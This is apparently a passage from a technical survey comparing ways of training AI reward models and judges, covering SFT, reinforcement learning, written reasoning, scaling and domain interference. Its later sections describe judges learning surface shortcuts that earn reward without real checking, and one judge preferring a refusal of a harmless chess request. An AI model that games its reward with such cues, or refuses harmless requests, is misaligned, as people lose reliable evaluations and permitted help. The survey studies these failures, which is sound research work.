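The cat pair shows why. Suppose the untrained judge picks the right answer in 75% of its outputs, 45% by checking the physics and 30% by some irrelevant route. The smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the wrong 25% and scale up the rest in proportion, so that it checks the physics in 60% of its outputs and takes the irrelevant route in 40%. The new judge's divergence from the old one is ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29. Now suppose SFT teaches the judge to open every assessment with the history of the thought experiment, which it previously did in 1% of its outputs. This judge may also be right every time, but its divergence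 from the untrained judge is at least ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect solution that the model can represent. The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, a version that explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment. The closest solution is not necessarily the best. In the example, the irrelevant route keeps its share of the correct outputs, and only pairs on which it leads to wrong verdicts can reduce that share.

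This explanation fits the cases where training made a judge worse than the untrained model, as SFT did for the image judge on pairs of images. It can't by itself explain why reinforcement learning made the image judge better than the untrained model on the same pairs, since a model that forgot nothing would only have matched the untrained one.

Researchers could extend Shenfeld and colleagues' method to judges, which the original study didn't test. They would measure how far each of several SFT and reinforcement-learning judges diverges from the starting model on the training pairs, and plot this against the judge's change in accuracy on distant benchmarks. If both kinds of judge fell on one curve, closeness to the starting model would account for the difference between the methods.

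### Reasoning before the verdict

A scalar reward model has to score a response in a single pass, and it can often match the training labels by relying on cues such as length or formatting. A judge that first solves the problem or writes criteria for the case can compare the responses with its solution or criteria, which are more relevant than those cues.

A theoretical argument also supports written reasoning, and Shan and colleagues apply it to value models. A transformer that answers without writing out its reasoning performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question. Under standard assumptions, it can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem in P. But these are worst-case results, so they don't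 show that comparing two chat responses needs the extra steps.

If reasoning makes a reward model rely less on surface cues, it should help most where those cues favour the wrong response. RM-Bench can test this directly because it varies the style of right and wrong responses separately. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare several reward models trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,201 examples.

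Their own model, LatentRM, has two parts. A generator reads all the responses to a prompt, then writes criteria, an assessment of each response and a score for each. A scalar model reads this text up to just before each written score and outputs its own number to replace it. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the log-probability of the correct ranking, computed from the scalar model's numbers. For a pair of responses, this reward is the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss, so it keeps rising as the correct response's lead grows, unlike J1's reward.

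Lee and colleagues also trained a "multitask" version, which rewards the generator for the ranking of its own written scores. In the table, rank agreement is Kendall's τ, from −1 (reversed ranking) to 1 (perfect ranking), on held-out examples from the training sources. The other columns show percentage accuracy on the two outside benchmarks.

| | Rank agreement | RM-Bench, style favours right response | RM-Bench, style favours wrong response | RM-Bench average | PPE Correctness |
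|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 0.673 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 0.497 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Reasoning judge, reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask version | 0.706 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The scalar model loses 25.1 points when the wrong response has the better style. The untrained judge loses 20.2 points, the judge trained with reinforcement learning 10.3, and LatentRM 2.2. LatentRM is less accurate than the scalar model when style favours the right response, as expected if it relies less on style. This is good evidence that these models rely less on surface cues. It also suggests that reasoning alone explains only part of the effect, because most of the reduction appears after training.

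LatentRM differs from the scalar model in more than its reasoning. The scalar model receives one response at a time, whereas LatentRM's generator receives them all. LatentRM also uses a second 4-billion-parameter model and much more computation. Its generator learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. The gains over the multitask version, 1.1 and 0.2 points, each come from a single training run, so LatentRM's particular reward may add very little.

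Results on the PPE Correctness benchmark are evidence against a general benefit from reinforcement learning. Training lowered the reasoning judge's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.0%, below the scalar model's. Accuracy fell on all five of the benchmark's tests, and on programming it fell from 56.9% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. J1 improved on the same benchmark, so the effect must depend on how the judge is trained. The judge that got worse had learned to rank whole lists by writing scores from 0 to 10, and tied scores could have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

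### Text instead of a number

Text output might help generalisation even if the judge writes no reasoning. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar models and answer-only judges on the same 400,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The first results column is accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs from the training collection, and the other two are outside benchmarks.

| | Training collection | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
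|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Answer-only judge, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Scalar model, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Answer-only judge, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

At both sizes, the scalar models do better on familiar material and the judges do better on unfamiliar material. The scalar models' lead is uncertain, because 2.5 points is 25 pairs and the standard error would be about 2 points if the models' errors were independent. The judges' lead of about 6 points on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs is much harder to explain by chance.

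Wang and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss gives such a strong signal that the scalar model overfits, while the judge has a noisier and harder task. But as their own derivation shows, the two losses have the same form. If z_A and z_B are the judge's raw scores for answering "A" and "B", and A is correct, its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = -\log\sigma(z_A-z_B),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with z_A and z_B in place of the two rewards. The cause must therefore lie elsewhere. The judge reads the two responses side by side, whereas the scalar model scores each one separately. The judge also keeps the language model's original output layer, whereas the scalar model gets a new one. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show which of them matters, or whether text output matters at all.

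Keeping the original output layer would help if the real cause were forgetting. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of limiting change during training, and both raised the 8B model's score but lowered the 3B model's. Freezing some weights changed the 8B judge's RewardBench score from 80.0% to 82.6% and the 3B judge's from 78.8% to 76.8%. Adding an ordinary text-prediction loss to the scalar model's training changed the 8B score from 74.1% to 77.4% and the 3B score from 72.8% to 71.2%.

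GRAM is an answer-only judge with an extra training stage, in which it learns to generate pairs of responses without preference labels. The 8B version scored 70.4% on the training collection and 85.1% on RewardBench, beating the scalar model and the ordinary judge on both. So a large gain on unfamiliar material doesn't require written reasoning or reinforcement learning.

The results of Lee and colleagues are evidence against text output being an advantage in itself. Their reasoning judge and the multitask version train their generators with the same reward, but the judge uses the written scores, while the multitask version uses numbers from a scalar model that reads the reasoning. The multitask version scores 0.4 points higher on RM-Bench and 7.9 points higher on PPE Correctness, so a number can generalise better than a text verdict when the model has written its reasoning.

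Shan and colleagues trained a value model, not a reward model, but their work is relevant to the same question. They compared their model with a standard value model, which outputs a number immediately, on test sets increasingly unlike the training data.

| Test set, from most to least like the training data | Error, written output | Error, numeric output | Gap | Gap as a share of the numeric error |
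|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (the training source) | 0.0531 | 0.0666 | 0.0135 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | 0.0796 | 0.1311 | 0.0515 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0249 | 0.0524 | 0.0275 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | 0.0300 | 0.0583 | 0.0283 | 48.5% |

The written version's relative advantage is more than twice as large on the two most distant sets as on the training source. The absolute gap is less regular. It is widest on MATH500, at 0.0515, and about 0.028 on the two most distant sets. The numeric model's error is also lower on AIME and GPQA than on its training source, so the sets evidently differ in more than their distance from the training data. The written version combines text output, reasoning and reinforcement learning, and its advantage could come from any of them.

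### Reasoning and reinforcement learning in a two-by-two comparison

To separate the effect of written reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to compare four judges with the same base model and data, one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. The studies covered so far include three of these four combinations.

| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
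| **Verdict only** | Answer-only judges of Wang and colleagues, verdict-only RM-R1, image judge trained by SFT | No example |
| **Reasoning, then verdict** | Distilled RM-R1, biomedical judge trained by SFT | J1, full RM-R1, image judge trained with GRPO, reasoning judge of Lee and colleagues |

RM-R1 is the only one of these projects to train judges with SFT without written reasoning, SFT with it, and reinforcement learning with it, but its reinforcement-learning stage used extra data. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) compares the same three methods outside judging, using models that translate Swiss legal texts. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning gave the best translations, but SFT with reasoning was not consistently better than SFT without it. This suggests that reasoning is useful only if the model learns to reason in a way that improves its own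 answers.

The translation study has weaknesses as a test of that idea. For SFT, An and colleagues paired DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the official translation instead of DeepSeek-R1's own, so the reasoning didn't always lead to the answer. They also tested on the same kind of legal text as they trained on, so the results don't measure performance on unfamiliar material.

The missing cell, reinforcement learning without reasoning, is informative because the two methods are so similar there. The judge's whole output is one letter, so it has no teacher's wording to copy. Let p be the probability that it gives the correct letter, and d the difference between its raw scores for the correct and wrong letters, so that p = σ(d). On average, each method pushes d upwards with a strength of

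$$\text{SFT: } 1-p, \qquad \text{GRPO: } \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

if the groups are large and the KL penalty and clipping have no effect. Both methods push the judge towards the label on every pair, and they differ only in how much weight each pair gets. When p is 0.5, both strengths are 0.5. When the judge is confidently wrong, with p at 0.05, SFT pushes with a strength of 0.95 and GRPO with 0.22. When it is confidently right, with p at 0.95, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.22. SFT therefore concentrates on pairs that the judge gets badly wrong, which include the mislabelled ones.

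If a judge generalises because it learns from its own text, GRPO should have little advantage over SFT in the verdict-only row. A clear advantage there would make the weighting of pairs a more likely cause. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell whether reinforcement learning helps by itself or only by improving the reasoning.

The cell for SFT with reasoning also needs an example of a judge that learns from its own text, because both judges there learned from a stronger model's. Researchers could have the judge write its own assessments throughout training and use SFT on those that reach the correct verdict. The chemistry experiment suggests that this judge would keep its existing abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO. If it also matched the GRPO judge on unfamiliar pairs, the benefit would come from learning on its own text. If it did no better than a distilled judge,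 that explanation would be wrong for judges, at least on the material tested.

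## What happens with more data, domains, compute and model size

A developer who wants a more accurate reward model can use a larger model, collect more preference pairs, cover more domains, sample several outputs for each judgement, or train for longer. Papers call all of these "scaling", but they have different effects on accuracy on unfamiliar material. For example, adding a domain to the training data can raise a benchmark score just because the model has now trained on that benchmark's domain.

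### Larger judges

On most of J1's six benchmarks, using a model almost nine times as large improved accuracy more than J1's training did. The 70B Llama model without that training is more accurate than the trained 8B judge on four of them, including PPE Correctness (65.7% against 59.2%) and JudgeBench (48.6% against 42.0%). The 8B judge has a clear lead only on RM-Bench (73.4% against 69.5%).

Training helped the larger model too. It gained more than the smaller one on PPE Correctness and less on RewardBench, where it had less room to improve. Two model sizes are too few to show whether gains from reinforcement learning transfer better in larger judges.

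Raychev and colleagues trained judges at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judges trained with GRPO agreed with the labels more often than the answer-only judges trained with SFT. The test pairs were stories from the same Reddit collection as the training pairs, so the result is in-distribution. Their scaling formulas describe how judge size affects the policies trained with the judges, not the judges' own accuracy.

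### More preference pairs

Most judges trained on different amounts of data also started from different models. *RM-OPD*, however, tests three judges trained by reinforcement learning from the same model, a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper compares several published judges on 16 sets of mathematics, code and safety comparisons, on which this 7B model averages 63.1% without judge training.

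RRM-7B, trained on part of a pool of about 420,000 pairs, averages 68.9%, and RM-R1, trained on roughly 70,000 pairs, averages 68.3%. *RM-OPD* trains a third judge with GRPO on 74,000 pairs, and this judge averages 72.7%. All of its training pairs came from the three tested domains, whereas the other two judges also trained on general chat. In this comparison, the match between training and test domains mattered more than the number of pairs.

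The recipes also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how more data would affect any one of them. To find out, researchers would have to train the same judge on, say, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs from one source and test each version on outside benchmarks.

### More domains

*RM-OPD* also adds domains one at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy for judges trained from the DeepSeek-distilled model, and each column is an average over four test sets. The last row shows three separate judges, each trained and tested on one domain.

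| GRPO training pairs | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| One specialist per domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |

The second row directly tests generalisation to new domains. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by 5.6 points, about half of what the code specialist gained, but lowered accuracy on safety by 3.7 points. Adding code pairs raised accuracy on code by only another 1.9 points.

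Judging mathematics and judging code both involve checking whether each step works. Judging safety requires a different skill. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent in chess. One response refuses and recommends sportsmanship. The other advises controlling the centre, developing pieces and attacking, and is better because the request is harmless. The judge trained on all three domains together preferred the refusal. Practice in checking algebra is unlikely to help with such a case.

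Safety accuracy rose by 19.4 points once training included safety pairs, but mathematics fell by 2.9. The researchers attribute such losses to interference. Let g_m and g_s be the gradients of the mathematics and safety losses, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. With learning rate η and weights λ_m and λ_s on the two domains, one update changes the mathematics loss by approximately

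$$\Delta L_m \approx -\eta\big[\lambda_m \lVert g_m\rVert^2 + \lambda_s\, g_m\cdot g_s\big].$$

The first term always reduces the loss. The second increases it if the gradients point in opposing directions, because g_m · g_s is then negative. Suppose that ‖g_m‖² is 1, ‖g_s‖² is 10, g_m · g_s is −3 and both weights are 0.5. The mathematics loss changes by −η(0.5 − 1.5) = +η, while the safety loss changes by −η(5 − 1.5) = −3.5η. The update lowers the average loss but makes the judge worse at mathematics.

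The clearest evidence for interference comes from a second starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 7,064 safety examples in RMB, the untrained model scored 78.4%, the safety specialist 79.0% and the mixed-domain judge 72.2%. The mixed-domain judge had trained on the same safety pairs as the specialist but scored six points below the untrained model, a gap far too large to be sampling error. With the DeepSeek-distilled model, however, the mixed-domain judge scored higher than the safety specialist on the same examples (67.3% against 66.2%), so interference depends on the starting model.

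It also explains less of the mixed-domain judge's weakness than the paper suggests. In the table, that judge trails the mathematics specialist by 5.2 points, but the judge in the second row, which also trained only on mathematics, trails the specialist by 3.0. The two mathematics-only judges presumably differ in training length or settings, and the same difference could account for much of the mixed-domain judge's shortfall.

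### Merging specialists into one judge

To address interference between domains, *RM-OPD* first trains three separate specialists with GRPO, one each for mathematics, code and safety. It then uses them as teachers for a single new judge through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates it. Reports from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and the developers of GLM describe similar methods for combining the skills of general-purpose language models.

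Training starts from the original, untrained model. For each pair of responses, the student writes eight assessments. The specialist for that domain reads each one and calculates how probable it would have found every token. If p is the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's, the training signal is

$$a = \log q - \log p.$$

This value replaces the advantage in GRPO. Suppose the student in the chess example calls the request aggressive, giving that word a probability of 0.4. If the safety specialist gives it 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.4) ≈ −2.08, and the update makes the word less probable. If the student then adds that this is ordinary chess language, and gives a token in that remark a probability of 0.3 where the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is +0.69. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage, based only on the final verdict, whereas on-policy distillation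 can correct the first and reinforce the second within one assessment.

The student learns from its own text under both methods, so who writes the text can't explain any difference between them. The methods differ in their training signal. On-policy distillation gives each token its own value, but that value measures agreement with the specialist, not correctness, so the student learns the specialist's mistake when the specialist is confidently wrong.

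Two additions complete the method. The first weights tokens to balance the domains. Mathematics assessments are long and contain 63% of the tokens the student generates, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety, so mathematics would dominate the updates in an unweighted average over tokens. The researchers therefore weight each token by its domain's target share, one third, divided by the domain's actual share. With these overall figures, the weight is about 0.53 for a mathematics token and about 2.26 for a safety token. The second addition gives the teachers written criteria that the student doesn't see. Under the safety criteria, for instance, refusing a harmless request counts as a real failure. The student learns to apply the criteria by matching a teacher that has them in its prompt.

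The table gives average accuracy over the 16 test sets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Mixed-domain GRPO | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Merged judge | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Specialists, each on its own domain | 77.4% | 75.1% |

The merged judge beats the mixed-domain judge by more than three points with either starting model. Compared with the specialists, it scores two points lower with one starting model and one point higher with the other. Some interference remains. On the RMB safety examples, the merged judge based on Qwen2.5 scored 73.9%, still well below the untrained model.

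Much of the merged judge's advantage may come from its domain weights and criteria rather than from distillation. On the 12 test sets used for the ablations, it averages 79.5%, which is 3.3 points higher than the mixed-domain judge's 76.2%. Removing the domain weights lowers its average by 1.9 points, and removing the criteria lowers it by 1.7. If these losses add up, the merged judge without either would be no better than the mixed-domain one. Mixed-domain GRPO could use similar domain weights, and a developer could put the criteria in the judge's prompt, so a fairer comparison would give both methods the weights and criteria. The merged judge also requires three specialist training runs before its own, and the criteria lengthen its assessments from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens.

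None of these gains transfers much to chat, which was not a training domain. On the RM-Bench chat comparisons, the mixed-domain judge scored 1.3 points below the untrained model, although it gained an average of 9.6 points in the three training domains. The merged judge gained only 1.6 points on chat, compared with 13.0 in those domains. When picking the best of several responses in professional writing, the merged judge scored 52.7% and the mixed-domain judge about 46%, but in creative writing, which judge did better depended on the judging format. Merging seems to combine skills that the specialists already have, with little benefit outside their domains.

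### More samples per judgement

Developers can also use more compute when running the judge, by sampling several assessments of the same responses and combining them. DeepSeek researchers designed DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from April 2025, for this purpose.

For each prompt, DeepSeek-GRM first generates principles, which are criteria for judging responses to that prompt. It then critiques each response against these principles and scores it from 1 to 10. Because every response gets its own score, the model can handle one response, two or many.

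In the first stage of training, the judge writes several assessments of each training example. The researchers discard assessments whose scores favour the wrong response, along with examples that the judge always gets right, and fine-tune the judge on the rest. In the second stage, they train the judge further with GRPO. It earns +1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, so it learns to write principles that lead to correct verdicts without anyone labelling the principles.

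The program combines samples by adding up their scores. Suppose three assessments of the Schrödinger's cat answers give the superposition answer 8, 7 and 6, and the entanglement answer 8, 5 and 6. Two of the three assessments are ties, but the totals are 21 and 19, so the superposition answer wins. With 32 samples, totals range from 32 to 320, a much finer scale than 1 to 10. Different samples can also apply different principles, so the total can reflect several ways of judging the responses.

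Some samples contain bad principles or mistaken critiques, so the researchers trained a scalar reward model, called the meta reward model, to predict whether an assessment is correct. It rates every sample, and only the higher-rated ones count towards the total.

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples can correct a judge's random errors but not systematic ones, such as a consistent preference for padded answers. If a judge picks the right response in 60% of independent samples, a majority vote over 33 samples is right about 88% of the time. At 40%, the vote is right only about 12% of the time. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which the judge is right more often than wrong. Raychev and colleagues found only modest gains from majority votes over five and 16 outputs, and used one output per response order when training policies.

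The DeepSeek researchers also trained a scalar model from the same starting model. Averaged over the two parts of PPE, the results were:

| | PPE |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one sample | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples with filtered votes | 65.2% |
| Scalar model | 67.5% |

The scalar model leads by 5.3 points when the judge writes one assessment. Having the judge write 32 assessments and filtering them with a second model narrows the gap to 2.3 points. PPE has nearly 23,000 pairs, so that gap is too large to be due to chance.

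This contradicts any general claim that reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning do better than scalar models on unfamiliar material. It doesn't establish that scalar models generally do better, because DeepSeek-GRM beat the scalar model on RewardBench and RMB. The scoring format may explain part of the difference. The responses in each PPE Correctness pair come from the same model and can be close in quality, which makes ties more likely on a ten-point scale. The improvement from adding up scores fits this explanation, but filtering and averaging would also help for other reasons. For a developer choosing between these two models, which one scores higher depends on whether they use PPE or RewardBench.

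### Scaling without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning is why judges improve with scale, judges trained in other ways should improve less. Several projects have scaled up reward models without reinforcement learning.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduced POLAR, a family of scalar models with a large pre-training stage of their own. In this stage, the model learns to recognise whether two responses come from the same policy, which needs no preference labels because the researchers know which policy wrote what. Afterwards they fine-tune it on ranked responses. The paper reports that the loss on held-out data follows a power law,

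$$L = \beta X^{\alpha},$$

where X is the number of parameters or the amount of compute, and α is negative. Each doubling of X multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^α. If α were −0.05, for example, every doubling would reduce the loss by 3.4%. The fits are close, with R² values of 0.989 for parameters and 0.991 for compute.

A predictable loss helps in planning a training run, but it doesn't make accuracy predictable. With a Bradley-Terry loss, increasing the preferred response's reward margin from 1 to 2 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.13, even though the reward model had already ranked the pair correctly. POLAR's curves also use held-out pre-training data, so they don't show how accuracy changes on unfamiliar preferences.

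Pre-trained models may already contain much of what a reward model needs. To judge images and text, Li, Fan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, 2026) left a Qwen3-VL model unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on its internal states. The scoring layer has a few thousand parameters and learns to score a caption from the web above an altered version of it. The researchers used labelled preferences only to choose which of Qwen3-VL's layers to read from. With the 32B model, this method matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks, using about a thousandth of the compute that fine-tuning takes.

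In one of their experiments, two scoring layers trained on separate halves of the same data tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, which are details in an answer that the image doesn't support. Equal benchmark scores therefore did not guarantee equal performance on a more specific task, even with similar training data.

Other projects scaled up preference data or the judge's own assessments. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models from 2025, was trained on 26 million pairs selected by people and language models working together. One of its 8B models had the highest pairwise accuracy in RMGAP's tests of changing preferences. GRAM-R2, a successor to GRAM, learns to write out its reasoning by self-training on unlabelled data. Salesforce researchers trained the FARE judges on about 2.5 million examples by repeated rejection sampling. In each round, the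 judge writes assessments, a program keeps those with correct verdicts, and the judge learns from them by SFT.

Rejection sampling is close to the missing experiment from the previous section, SFT on a judge's own correct assessments. Raychev and colleagues tried a method of this kind, called STaR, on a 4B judge and compared it with two others on the same held-out stories:

| Training | Agreement with labels |
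|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR, on the judge's own reasoning | 60.7% |
| Distillation from a 32B model's reasoning | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The STaR judge trained on text it wrote itself but gained only 0.7 points, well within sampling error on 1,000 pairs, while the GRPO judge gained 23.2. In this experiment, writing its own training text was not enough for the STaR judge to come close to GRPO. The large gap favours reinforcement learning, but the test stories came from the same collection as the training stories. The own-text explanation concerns unfamiliar material, where the methods could rank differently. Raychev and colleagues also describe this as a test of their particular recipes, so a STaR run with more rounds or samples might do better.

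RISE-Judge, a published 7B judge from the Qwen2.5 family, was trained with SFT followed by DPO, without online reinforcement learning. It averages 74.1% over the 16 test sets in *RM-OPD*, ahead of the mixed-domain GRPO judge based on Qwen2.5 (71.5%) and the corresponding version of RM-R1 (71.2%). The training data differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does show that judges trained with GRPO don't consistently outperform other judges of the same size.

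RISE-Judge's scores on mathematics suggest that it has learned a shortcut. It gets 99.3% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but 59.8% on RM-Bench's, about the same as untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It may be recognising machine-written text, which, as described earlier, is a clue in RewardBench's mathematics pairs but not in RM-Bench's. Leaving RewardBench's mathematics pairs out of the average reduces RISE-Judge's lead over the mixed-domain judge from 2.7 points to 1.8.

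### Longer training and curves that level off

Accuracy can't rise forever, so a power law is a poor description of it over a long run. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Khatri and colleagues (October 2025) instead fitted a curve that levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

R(C) is the accuracy after compute C, R_0 is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises. With a starting accuracy of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a B of 1, a model reaches 70% at C_mid, 75% at three times that compute and 78% at nine times.

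The curve can show whether a change to the training recipe raises the ceiling or only helps the model approach the same ceiling sooner. A short run can't always distinguish the two, since a model that improves quickly may level off early. If researchers can estimate the ceiling from a fraction of the compute, they can choose a recipe before starting the full run.

Estimates of the ceiling are unreliable if made too early. Raychev and colleagues report a 4B judge's accuracy at seven points during GRPO training. The table compares these measurements with two versions of the formula, with compute measured in training steps. One version has a ceiling of 90%, a C_mid of 207 steps and a B of 2.1. The other has a ceiling of 100%, a C_mid of 282 steps and a B of 1.84.

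| Steps | Measured | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 50 | 61.5% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| 150 | 68.7% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| 200 | 71.5% | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| 250 | 79.2% | 77.8% | 77.6% |
| 300 | 82.3% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| 1,200 | – | 89.3% | 97.4% |

Both curves stay within three points of every measurement and within one point of each other up to step 300, but they are eight points apart at step 1,200. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R_0)(C/C_mid)^B, so a later midpoint can offset a higher ceiling. Only measurements from the flatter part of the curve can distinguish the two curves, and this judge's accuracy was still rising.

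The run had not exhausted its data either. With 16 prompts per step, the judge had trained on 4,800 prompts by step 300, roughly a ninth of those available when each pair appears in both orders. A longer run would therefore have added new pairs as well as more steps, and a curve from a single run can't separate their effects.

A scaling law that closely fits its measurements may not hold beyond them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this in Craftax, a video game for reinforcement-learning research. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best performance achievable for each amount of compute didn't follow a single log-linear law throughout training. A reinforcement-learning agent's data change as it learns, which is one reason to expect such laws to be less stable than those for ordinary language-model training. A judge trained on a fixed set of pairs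 is less affected, because only its own assessments change.

The fits discussed here describe success on mathematics problems, POLAR's validation loss, and the ratings of Raychev and colleagues' policies. A curve showing accuracy on outside benchmarks would be more useful for studying generalisation. Researchers could produce this curve with little extra compute by taking the checkpoints they already save when training a judge and testing them on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs. Results on familiar pairs can't replace results on unfamiliar ones. For example, during reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues' reasoning judge improved on examples from its training sources but became less accurate on PPE Correctness.

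## Correct verdicts reached for poor reasons

A judge can improve on familiar pairs while getting worse on others if it learns a shortcut, meaning a surface cue that often matches the labels in its training data. An outcome-only reward doesn't discourage this, because it doesn't depend on how the judge reached its verdict.

Having only two options makes the problem worse, because a method that has nothing to do with quality still picks the better response about half the time. A method that relies on something that tends to accompany quality, such as detail, is right more often. By comparison, a bad method for solving a mathematics problem rarely produces the right number.

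### How a shortcut can earn more than checking

Suppose a judge can decide which of two responses is better in either of two ways. It can choose the more detailed response, which is the better one in 80% of the training pairs. Or it can check the facts in ten steps, each of which it gets right 97% of the time. If any mistake leads to the wrong verdict, checking gives the right verdict about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), so choosing the more detailed response earns more reward.

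GRPO can reinforce one method over the other only on pairs where their verdicts differ. If their errors are independent, only the cue is right on about 21% of pairs and only checking is right on about 15%, so training shifts the judge towards the cue. If each step were 99% reliable, checking would succeed about 90% of the time and training would shift the judge towards checking instead. But the judge may never become that reliable, because GRPO has fewer checks to reinforce as the judge writes fewer of them.

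The cue picks the right response in 80% of the training pairs, but a judge that relies on it would do worse than chance on a benchmark where the wrong response is usually more detailed.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

The judge's stated reasons might reveal a shortcut that accuracy on the training pairs can't. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators. They work mainly in Alibaba's Qwen team and are not the group that developed GRAM.

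The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which expert annotators explain their choices. For 1,000 pairs covering general conversation, code, science and several languages, GPT-5 split the explanations into single, specific reasons. It dropped vague remarks, duplicates and contradictions, which left three to seven reasons per pair. The judge lists up to five reasons of its own before giving its verdict. A second language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully each of the judge's reasons covers a human one. Each reason can match only one reason on the other list, so one broad statement can't count as covering several human reasons.

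Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}.$$

N is the number of pairs, |R_h| is the number of human reasons for a pair, and S is the total score of the best one-to-one matching.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips that use the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred response B and gave four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B.

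| Human reason | Found by o3 | Found by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |
| **Rationale consistency** | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/4 = 0 |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, but didn't count the characters. The fourth human reason counts against B, so the measure gives credit for matching human reasons, even those that don't support the verdict.

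Across 19 language models, the highest consistency was only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue different ones later. The study has no evidence of this, and "shortcut learning" describes its findings better.

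### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on HelpSteer3 using two different rewards. One was the usual outcome-only reward. The other multiplied it by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times R_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P_k\, I_k.$$

I_k is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of the first k reasons that match. This score, called average precision, is higher when the matching reasons come first. For the Tips pair, a judge that lists three matching reasons first scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If two vague reasons precede them, it scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. A judge scores 0 if its verdict is wrong, however good its reasons are, or if its verdict is correct but none of its reasons match, as with o3-mini.

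The two rewards had opposite effects on rationale consistency. The creative-writing test has 207 pairs with reasons from a different group of annotators.

| | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome-only reward | 0.211 | 0.168 |
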